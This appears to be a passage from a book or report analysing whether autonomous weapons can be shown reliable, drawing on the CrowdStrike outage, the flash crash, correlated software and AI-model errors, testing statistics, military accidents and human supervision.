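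In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of description with 21 fields, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), but Falcon mistakenly supplied only 20 pieces of information to compare with them. Tests did not catch the error because the test files had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing information. The company then sent customers one such file on 5 March and three more in April, and all four worked as expected, according to an earlier CrowdStrike review.

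On 19 July the company sent out a file that did specify something in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 pieces of information. When Falcon tried to retrieve the 21st, it read past the end of the list in the computer's memory, and Windows crashed.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crippled millions of computers around the world. Microsoft put the number at about 8.5 million. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

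The fault was on customers' computers for months before it did any harm, so anyone measuring Falcon's error rate in June would have found nothing wrong with that part of the program. Every computer then received the trigger at nearly the same time, and the correction came 78 minutes later, too late to help those that had already crashed. Airbus was much luckier with the fault that led to its A320 recall, because it appeared on one aircraft first.

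CrowdStrike could have made the failure much smaller. It had not put these files through the same tests and reviews as full software updates, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. It now sends each new file to a small group of computers first, and customers can choose when and where to install it. The July file crashed computers soon after it arrived, so sending it to a small group first would probably have let CrowdStrike stop the failure early.

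Weapons that crashed as computers do would not attack bystanders, but they would leave their owners defenseless. The comparison with computers is closest for weapons that receive frequent updates to keep up with new enemy equipment, and weakest for older weapons whose software rarely changes.

### The flash crash

Automated systems can also fail together when they run different software. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell nearly 10 percent within minutes. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote two American regulators' explanation.

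At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index and worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other firms' programs bought many of the contracts and soon resold them. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although no more people wanted to own the contracts than before. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 of them. By then the waiting offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day.

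A safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which their price stabilized and began to recover. The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades.

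Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash. Scharre notes that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day, and that one official thought the manipulation had helped cause the crash. In a 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but contributed to it. They also found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell, so the programs apparently made matters worse by trading as usual in unusual conditions. Staff at the SEC (2020), the main regulator of American stock markets, similarly concluded that automated trading in general improves markets in normal conditions but may in some forms worsen periods of stress.

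The flash crash shows that using a variety of systems may not prevent a disaster. Competing firms had written the trading programs and kept them secret from one another, so nobody could have tested how they would behave together. Autonomous weapons on opposite sides of a border couldn't be tested together either. If each side's weapons reacted to the other's, they could turn a small incident into a battle even though both worked as designed.

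Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too fast. The first ones for individual shares halted trading for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. According to the Jacobs Levy Center (2023) at the University of Pennsylvania, they halted large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of a single mistaken trade, and trading reopened badly afterward. From 2013 regulators replaced them with price bands. SIFMA (2020), a trade association for securities firms, says these block trades too far above or below the average price of the previous five minutes.

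The bands did not prevent further disruption. On 24 August 2015, the most heavily traded fund had fallen by more than 5 percent before the stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and Scharre counts more than 1,000 trading halts on one day that month. Separate circuit breakers stop the entire market after a fall of 7 percent. They did so in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the MWCB Working Group's review found that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm.

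Automatic pauses can therefore work, although regulators needed several attempts to design them. But markets have a regulator that every trader must obey, and Scharre points out that nobody can call a time-out in a war. Nobody can cancel an attack afterward either, the way the exchanges canceled trades.

### Programs that fail together

Giving weapons different software might stop a single bug from disabling them all. Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, so that a majority vote among several programs would override the one that was wrong. Two American computer scientists, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

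Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed. The students had often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, and even different mistakes sometimes made programs fail on the same unusual inputs.

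Variety still helped a great deal. An average program alone was wrong about 700 times in a million. Knight and Leveson's results imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong about 37 times in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong only about once in a million, so an army that assumed independence would have expected a system more than 30 times as reliable as the one it got.

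Modern AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

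Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that harder questions did not seem to explain much of this trend. If the same is true of target recognizers, an army that bought the two best ones could get less protection against shared faults than it expected. Kim and colleagues found two models that gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. A buyer could easily have taken them for independent products, since they were sold by different companies and had no publicly stated connection.

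*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from three companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where zero means the errors are unrelated and one means they rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

These studies tested how language models, some of them now old, answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons. Some agreement on wrong answers also comes from the questions rather than the models. A question may have a tempting wrong answer that would fool people too, or its official answer may be mistaken. But models that learn from similar data plausibly acquire similar gaps, and because pictures of enemy missiles are scarce, weapons trained on them could well share such gaps.

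### Mistakes that people share

Scharre argues that human variety protects armies against mass failure, because thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way".

Large numbers of people have made the same mistake, though. On the night of 11 July 1943, 144 American transport planes carried paratroopers to Sicily, where German aircraft had recently been bombing the Allied fleet. One gun opened fire on the transports, and gunners on the ships and the shore joined in. They shot down 23 planes and caused about 300 casualties. Commanders had sent warnings that the planes were coming, but not every gunner received them. The gunners were expecting more bombers, and each new gun that fired must have made the other gunners surer that the planes were German.

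False information can mislead people just as uniformly. The A-10 pilots at Nasiriyah all acted on the same false report, and other pilots would probably have done so too. When headquarters mistakenly puts a hospital on a target list, every crew that receives the list has the same wrong target. Training can also make people more alike, which is partly its purpose. Scharre quotes an Army investigation that criticized Patriot crews in general for "trusting the system without question", so a different crew might well have approved the shot at the Tornado too.

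The human forecasters' correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 also suggests that people are not fully independent. When a tenth of the 1,000 weapons' risk comes from a common cause, the correlation between any two weapons' errors is about 0.1, the low end of the human range. Suppose a tenth of people's 2 percent risk also came from a cause that affected all of them or none. The chance of a mass human failure would then be 0.2 percent, twice the machines' 0.1 percent. People would make more errors on average and be more likely to fail all at once, which would leave no reason to prefer them.

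But a correlation does not show how many people fail together, because many small groups, each making its own mistake, could produce the same figure. Soldiers' mistakes seem closer to this pattern. They spread through a briefing, a radio channel or the sight of neighbors firing, so they tend to stay within a crew, a battalion or a fleet. Even over Sicily, most of the transports got through. Identical software, however, can fail in the same way in places that have no contact with each other.

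Scharre therefore overstates how independent people are, but he is probably right that their mistakes usually affect fewer weapons. Human operators provide less protection in a semi-autonomous system, where many of them receive suggestions from the same software. If they tend to accept those suggestions, a single bug can mislead them all.

### Limiting the damage

Militaries can lower any of the terms in the damage formula, but only at a price.

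Suppose an army divides its 1,000 weapons equally among four programs, each with its own 1 percent chance of a fault that affects every copy. Some group of weapons will fail in about 4 percent of campaigns, instead of 1 percent with a single program, but the failure will usually involve 250 weapons instead of 1,000. The average is still ten failures per campaign. The change is worthwhile for an army that could survive 250 failures but not 1,000. However, the army has to pay for and test four programs, which may leave less time to test each one. If all four are trained on the same few pictures of a Russian missile launcher, they may also share the same faults.

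Staggered release, which CrowdStrike adopted, limits how many weapons receive a new fault at once. But weapons still waiting for the update keep their old software, which the enemy may have just learned to fool. The method also catches only faults that appear during the trial. CrowdStrike's four files in the spring of 2024 would have passed such a trial because they worked everywhere.

A smaller magazine limits how many attacks one weapon can make, but an army that wants to hit the same number of targets will need more weapons. Four hundred drones with one missile each can make as many wrong attacks as 50 drones with eight. Small magazines help mainly if commanders launch the drones in batches and check the results before sending more. But launching in batches gives the enemy time to hide, and it rules out overwhelming enemy defenses by attacking with everything at once.

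Designers can also make a weapon shut down or fly home after a set time. A drone that attacks twice an hour could do little harm in 20 minutes. But the Harpy stays in the air for hours because radar crews can switch off their radars when they expect an attack. With a 20-minute limit, the crews could wait until it was gone.

A circuit breaker for weapons might require new permission after, say, three attacks in ten minutes. The first circuit breakers for share trading often halted it unnecessarily, and one for weapons would have the same defect. A ship's guns fire fastest when many missiles are arriving, so the breaker would tend to stop them when the crew needed them most. An enemy could also trip it by sending three cheap decoys ahead of the real attack.

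## Whether reliability can be shown before use

The calculations about mass failure assumed that an army knew its weapons' failure rates, such as a 0.1 percent chance per campaign of a fault that affects every copy. A real army would have to find out these rates, preferably before a war. Whether tests can do this depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

### How many clean tests it takes

A weapon that passes *n* tests without an error may still have an error rate above zero, because a weapon that seldom errs will often pass a short series of tests by luck. If the chance of an error in each test is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, called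 the *rule of three*, means that the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* after *n* clean tests.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Errors in a million exposures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 |

A missile that hits the right target in 30 out of 30 live firings may still be wrong almost one time in ten. A single error during the tests raises the number of firings needed to show the same reliability by more than half.

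Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

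Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's estimate. But they covered most of it carrying passengers on public roads, so the evidence came from using the cars rather than from testing them beforehand. An army could collect this kind of evidence only by using its weapons in combat.

Scharre uses the third row of the table to show that a weapon with a low error rate can still make many wrongful attacks. He imagines officials who might reasonably think an autonomous weapon safe because tests have verified that its chance of fratricide is one in 10,000. The Patriots in Iraq encountered friendly forces at least a million times, and in a million encounters this weapon would make about 100 wrongful attacks. To expect no more than one, the officials would need an error rate of one in a million, and three million tests without an error to confirm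 it.

Testers need fewer tests if they know where the errors will occur. Suppose a missile battery errs only when an aircraft is silent and descending toward it, and only one exposure in 1,000 is like that. If the battery errs in fewer than one in 1,000 of these hard cases, its overall error rate is below one in a million. Testers could confirm this with 3,000 error-free tests of hard cases instead of three million tests across all cases. This works only if they have thought of every kind of hard case and know how common each will be, and an enemy can make a hard case more common.

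Optimists often make the more modest claim that machines choose the wrong target less often than soldiers do. If soldiers choose wrongly 2 percent of the time and machines 1 percent, testers would need about 2,300 staged decisions by each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is expensive but possible. The pessimists' worry about mass failure is much harder to settle. In the earlier example, people were the better choice if the chance of a fault in every weapon was above about 1.1 percent per campaign. Ruling out a chance that high by experience alone would take about 270 campaigns without a mass failure.

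### Tests that resemble the war

The rule of three assumes that each test is a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the weapon. Thirty thousand tests with aircraft that fly past and identify themselves correctly would provide almost no evidence about how the weapon would respond to an aircraft that sends no identification. Repeating nearly the same test also adds little evidence, even if testers count each repetition separately.

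The US Navy's tests of Aegis, the combat system on the USS Vincennes, fell well short of this condition. Three weeks after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 in 1988, government auditors published a report based on interviews they had finished before the disaster. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes what they and others found. Some tests took place on land in New Jersey, at a site that could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one on ships. At sea, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an attack was about to begin when aircraft left the test area. The crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of the threat in advance, whereas the Vincennes encountered an airliner that had taken off during a gun battle.

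People who are trying to fool a machine are even harder to represent. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, they asked eight Marines to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, and two hid under a cardboard box. The system had learned to recognize people walking, so this was a case of distribution shift, and the Marines found it within a day.

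A real enemy has more time than testers do and is more inventive. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that the United States fielded Switchblade attack drones quickly after limited initial tests, and that the drones performed poorly in Ukraine because they were not ready for Russian jamming. More tests in an American desert would not have helped unless testers had imitated the jamming. Even those tests would have shown only how the drones coped with Russia's methods at the time.

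Testers also have to evaluate the version of the system that will fly. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition programs for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory counterparts, because a drone can carry only limited weight and battery power.

Armies can at least stage exercises in which skilled opponents try to defeat a weapon, as the marines did. These exercises are good for finding faults, but they don't produce an error rate, because nobody knows how often a future enemy will try each trick or which tricks the opposing team missed.

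### Software that should almost never fail

Engineers faced a version of this problem when they began to let computers fly airliners. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual aim for a flight control system is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Ten thousand computers running at once would still take about 34 years.

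Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One was to measure how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. They argued that nobody can trust such a trend so far beyond the data. The other was to run several different programs and multiply their failure rates, so that three programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail together once in a billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson had already shown that they may not. Confirming independence at such low rates would take as many tests as the shortcut was supposed to save.

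Aviation regulators therefore check how engineers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested flight software, rather than asking manufacturers to measure its failure rate. The safety record of airliners suggests that this works well, though the 737 MAX passed the same kind of scrutiny before its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for weapons that don't need to be so reliable. Nobody expects soldiers to make only one mistake in a billion hours, and an army might accept a drone that chose the wrong truck once in 1,000 attacks. Their argument applies to failures that an army could not tolerate even once, such as a whole fleet attacking its own side or starting a war.

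When no one can measure a failure rate, people estimate it, and their estimates can differ enormously. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle. Working engineers said about one in 100 flights, while managers said one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Scharre takes this as a sign that an organization's pressures can distort its estimates of risk. An army that has just spent billions on a weapon would be under similar pressure.

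### What proof and simulation add

A formal proof covers every input a program could receive, while tests cover only a sample. Engineers write down in mathematical terms what the program must do, then use logic to show that the code always does it. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. A proof that Falcon could never read past the end of a list would have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, even if nobody had anticipated the file that caused it.

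But a proof shows only that the code matches the written requirement. Boeing's engineers could perhaps have proved that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever its one sensor read too high, and both planes would still have crashed. For target recognition, even writing the requirement is difficult, and engineers train neural networks because they can't define a missile launcher in terms of pixels.

Engineers can prove some things about neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise drones how to avoid a collision. Each network received only five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly what advice would be wrong. A photograph contains millions of numbers, and nobody can list which combinations show a soldier surrendering.

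Proof therefore seems most useful for limits on a weapon's use. Engineers might prove that the software never gives the order to fire outside a certain area, after a certain time or more than three times. The guarantee would hold even if the target recognizer were wrong about everything, provided the weapon's position data were correct. An enemy could use false satellite signals to draw the weapon out of the area while its software still calculated a position inside, and the proof would not rule out firing there.

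Simulation can't cover every situation, but it makes running three million tests practical and can include situations too dangerous to stage. Its weakness is that a simulator contains only what its designers put into it. Three million simulated attacks can show that a weapon seldom errs in the simulation, but someone must then show that the simulation is similar enough to the real world. Simulated battles are useful for finding faults and choosing which real tests to run, but they are much weaker as proof that no faults remain.

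### Weapons that change after their tests

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If a weapon keeps learning in the field after testing, its software changes and, strictly speaking, the new version has passed no tests. It may perform better on average and still have a new fault. The enemy can also influence what the weapon learns by choosing what to show it.

Armies could avoid part of the problem by letting a weapon collect data in the field but changing its software only at base, after testers have run the new version on a library of old cases. These tests would catch a version that could no longer recognize a friendly tank, but not one that had learned a harmful behavior nobody had thought to test for. If armies never changed the software, the test results would stay valid only as long as the enemy didn't adapt.

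The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. This requirement is sensible, but small changes might add up to a large one even if none of them seems substantial.

AI now writes some of the new code. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A reviewer may miss a subtle fault, and has more code to read as AI produces changes faster.

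In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, the captain of a warship put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat, a defense official told Steckler. Steckler presents this as a lack of trust that slows the adoption of AI. The decision was also reasonable, because the captain knew roughly how the old software behaved and would have had to learn about the new one during missile attacks.

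### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people test and run them. The parts of these systems interact in so many ways that nobody can foresee all the combinations. The systems are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects the next and leaves people little time to step in.

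Perrow's main example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag for something else hid the light that would have shown the valve was closed. The reactor shut itself down but was still hot. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing about 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

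Each fault was minor, and engineers could have prevented any of them. Testing each part separately would probably have found little wrong. The trouble came from the combination of faults, and the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of parts. In a system with 100 parts, there are 4,950 ways for two to fail together and almost four million ways for four to fail together.

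Scharre thinks autonomous weapons would fit Perrow's description, and that enemies increase the risk by deliberately searching for harmful combinations. He concludes that testing and training can reduce accidents, but that some are inevitable over a long enough time.

Any accident with a chance above zero is inevitable given enough time, and so is every kind of mistake that soldiers make. The rate matters more, because an inevitable accident could happen once a month or once in 1,000 years. Perrow's more useful claim is that people can't calculate this rate beforehand, because they don't know all the ways failures can combine. This claim fits the record of the shuttle better than that of airliners, which are also complex and tightly coupled but have become extremely safe through decades of accidents and repairs.

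Other researchers have studied *high-reliability organizations*, which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Their members are highly trained, expect things to go wrong, study near misses and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

The US Navy's submarine service is the best military example. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it created SUBSAFE, a program that controls the design, materials, construction and testing of the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface if water gets in. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, when an admiral described the program to Congress. It had lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

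The difference is much too large to be luck, though submarines also improved in other ways after 1915. It is good evidence that a military can make a complex and dangerous machine safe. But Scharre doubts that others could copy the submarine service's success. The service is small and unusual even within the American military, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Nuclear weapons, which armed forces presumably handle with more care than anything else, have a less reassuring record. In 2007 a US Air Force bomber flew across the country with six nuclear weapons on board without its crew knowing, and nobody noticed until the next day.

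SUBSAFE's task is also much narrower than choosing targets. Inspectors can examine a weld and calculate what pressure it will withstand, without having to account for an opponent looking for the weakest one. An army could probably run a similar program more easily for the parts of a weapon that prevent it from firing in the wrong place or at the wrong time than for the software that recognizes a tank.

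### Faults that begin with the contract

Perrow and his critics mostly studied systems already in use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that many military accidents begin years earlier, when officials order the software. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor designs and writes the program, and soldiers try it only near the end. By then it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 percent of decisions affecting safety were made in the first, conceptual stage.

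In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, asked for a display that showed directly whether an aircraft was climbing. The Vincennes crew had no such display. Jaffe had served on warships in Vietnam, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. He says the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

Finding a fault in a weapon does not prevent accidents if the army then fields the weapon unchanged. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Before 2003, tests had also shown that Patriot could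 mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. The Army did not correct this fault or cover it in operators' training.

In Ding's third accident, which involved no weapon, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The crew were confused about which station controlled the ship's steering and propellers. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. When it surveyed crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly wanted the throttles back.

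For contrast, Ding describes the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles, with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the unit fixed it within 12 hours.

These cases are a convincing argument for having soldiers try out software early. They are weaker evidence that doing so lowers the accident rate, since Ding chose three accidents and one success, all American, and the success was a scheduling program used for 17 days. He acknowledges that continuous changes may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control. His remedy also conflicts with the rule of three. Software that changes every week is more likely to suit its users, but no version is in use long enough to build up a long clean record. Armies might resolve this by changing displays and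 controls often and the code that permits firing very rarely.

### What standard to set

Simpson and Müller would accept a machine that puts civilians at less risk than a human soldier does. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that this kind of comparison is badly framed, because it is only useful to ask whether a weapon is reliable for a certain task in the hands of a certain user, not whether it is reliable in itself. He would instead compare people using conventional weapons with people using autonomous ones, within the institutions that train and command them.

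The loss of the Tornado supports his view. The same Patriot battery would have been less dangerous with its communications equipment, the right identification codes and a crew trained to wait before firing. Testing the battery alone would have missed all three factors. His approach also accounts for how a fallible weapon can be used safely, such as when a commander keeps it out of towns.

But judging the whole institution makes reliability harder to demonstrate. If a weapon's error rate depends on the unit and the task, testers need separate trials for each combination, and they could seldom run enough for even one. Institutions also change faster than hardware. A weapon that is safe with well-trained operators may pass to hastily trained recruits after a year of heavy losses, or to a foreign buyer. A manufacturer could also blame the user for every accident, much as the Navy at first blamed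 the McCain's crew.

Wood's point also matters less the more autonomous a weapon is. An institution can choose where and when to launch a drone, but once the drone is out of contact, even well-trained staff at headquarters can't correct its mistakes. The drone's own reliability then matters more than a rifle's would.

Armies can send recruits to war after a few months of training, without millions of clean tests, because each recruit resembles millions of earlier ones whose mistakes armies have seen and learned to expect. New software has no such predecessors, so armies have to use tests to learn what mistakes to expect from it.

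It seems reasonable to treat common mistakes and rare mass failures differently. For common mistakes, an army can require a weapon to do better in realistic tests than soldiers with the same sensors. No feasible number of tests would be enough for rare mass failures, so the army has to limit what one could destroy by restricting the weapon's area, operating time and ammunition. Engineers can check, or even prove, that these restrictions hold.

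### American rules since 2023

American law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, with typical soldiers as users. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 15 percent of the cost of developing guided weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, adds requirements for autonomous weapons. According to a summary by Senator Ruben Gallego in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), these weapons must work as intended, stay within a geographic area, resist enemy manipulation and allow operators to end an attack.

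The directive sets no maximum error rate. It also lacks specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Officials can therefore demand more of a missile than of a small drone, but they can also decide that 30 firings without an error are enough.

In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Schmidt and Guertin, two former heads of the office, warned in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025) that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". They have an obvious attachment to the office, but their concern is well founded, because autonomous weapons need more tests than older ones.

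CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to be public. Annual reviews could strengthen the rules as easily as weaken them.

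The department's new policy on weapons that shoot down drones suggests that faster approval is one of its priorities. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes the policy as an attempt to reform slow approvals. According to a department announcement published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay itself as a risk, reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions and give written reasons for any refusal. They may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

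Test data can be reused without loss when the weapon and conditions are identical, and leaving a base without defenses against drones is also dangerous. But it is hard to decide which cases are comparable. Tests on an empty range don't establish that a gun is reliable beside a busy airport, and an official who must justify every refusal to reuse data, but not every approval, has a reason to overlook the difference.

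Ukraine has gone furthest in trading testing for speed. Approving an unmanned system there used to take one to two years and now sometimes takes two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler. That works for cheap drones with human pilots, which usually fail by missing. It would work less well for a weapon that chose its own targets, because its users might discover a fault only after it had hit the wrong people.

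## Whether a human supervisor catches the failures

Tests can't find every fault, so armies often rely on a person to catch the ones that remain. Scharre calls the choice between humans and machines a false one. He would combine them, so that machines supply speed and precision while people handle situations nobody planned for.

### Three jobs for one person

Scharre divides what people now do in an attack into three roles. An *essential operator* does something the weapon can't work without, such as steering it. A *moral agent* judges whether the attack is justified, for example whether a target is worth the likely harm to people nearby. A *fail-safe* watches for malfunctions or changed circumstances and stops the attack if necessary.

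One American crew performed all three roles during NATO's air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a weapon that an officer on the jet steers by watching video from its nose. Headquarters had supplied the coordinates, but the crew couldn't find the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church, but no radar that anyone could positively identify.

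A weapon that simply flew to the coordinates would probably have hit the church. The officer was watching the screen closely because he had to steer. Scharre expects machines to take over steering and wants people to keep the other two roles, but someone with nothing to steer might not have watched it as closely in those last twelve seconds.

His model for dividing the work is C-RAM, a system that defends American bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Radars track the incoming rounds, and software aims the gun and marks off a zone around each friendly aircraft where the gun will not fire. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorize the shot.

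An error therefore has to get past both the software and the person. But if the operator's screen shows only what the same radars and software have detected, the operator won't see an aircraft they miss. Scharre gives no figures on how often operators have refused a shot, so it is hard to tell how much they help. He also warns that operators are in the loop "in name only" if they trust the machine without question, as the Patriot crews did.

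### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to strike back. He thought the United States would never start a nuclear war with just five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

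Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do." Petrov used his knowledge of how nuclear wars might start, which the warning system did not have. The case shows that a person can catch an error by noticing that it makes no sense in context.

Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war. As Scharre acknowledges, nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a report of an attack, and they might have doubted it for the same reason he did. His case also doesn't show how often other officers would act as he did. If the missiles had been real, he would have wasted some of the few minutes his country had to respond.

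Petrov's reasoning would not have worked in every false alarm. In 1980 a faulty computer chip led American commanders to tell the president's national security adviser that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. An officer who asked only whether the number made sense would have believed it, because it was plausible for a real attack. In 1995 Russia detected a Norwegian rocket that scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It resembled an American nuclear missile. A single missile made no sense as a full attack, but it could have been an opening shot meant to blind Russian satellites, so the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

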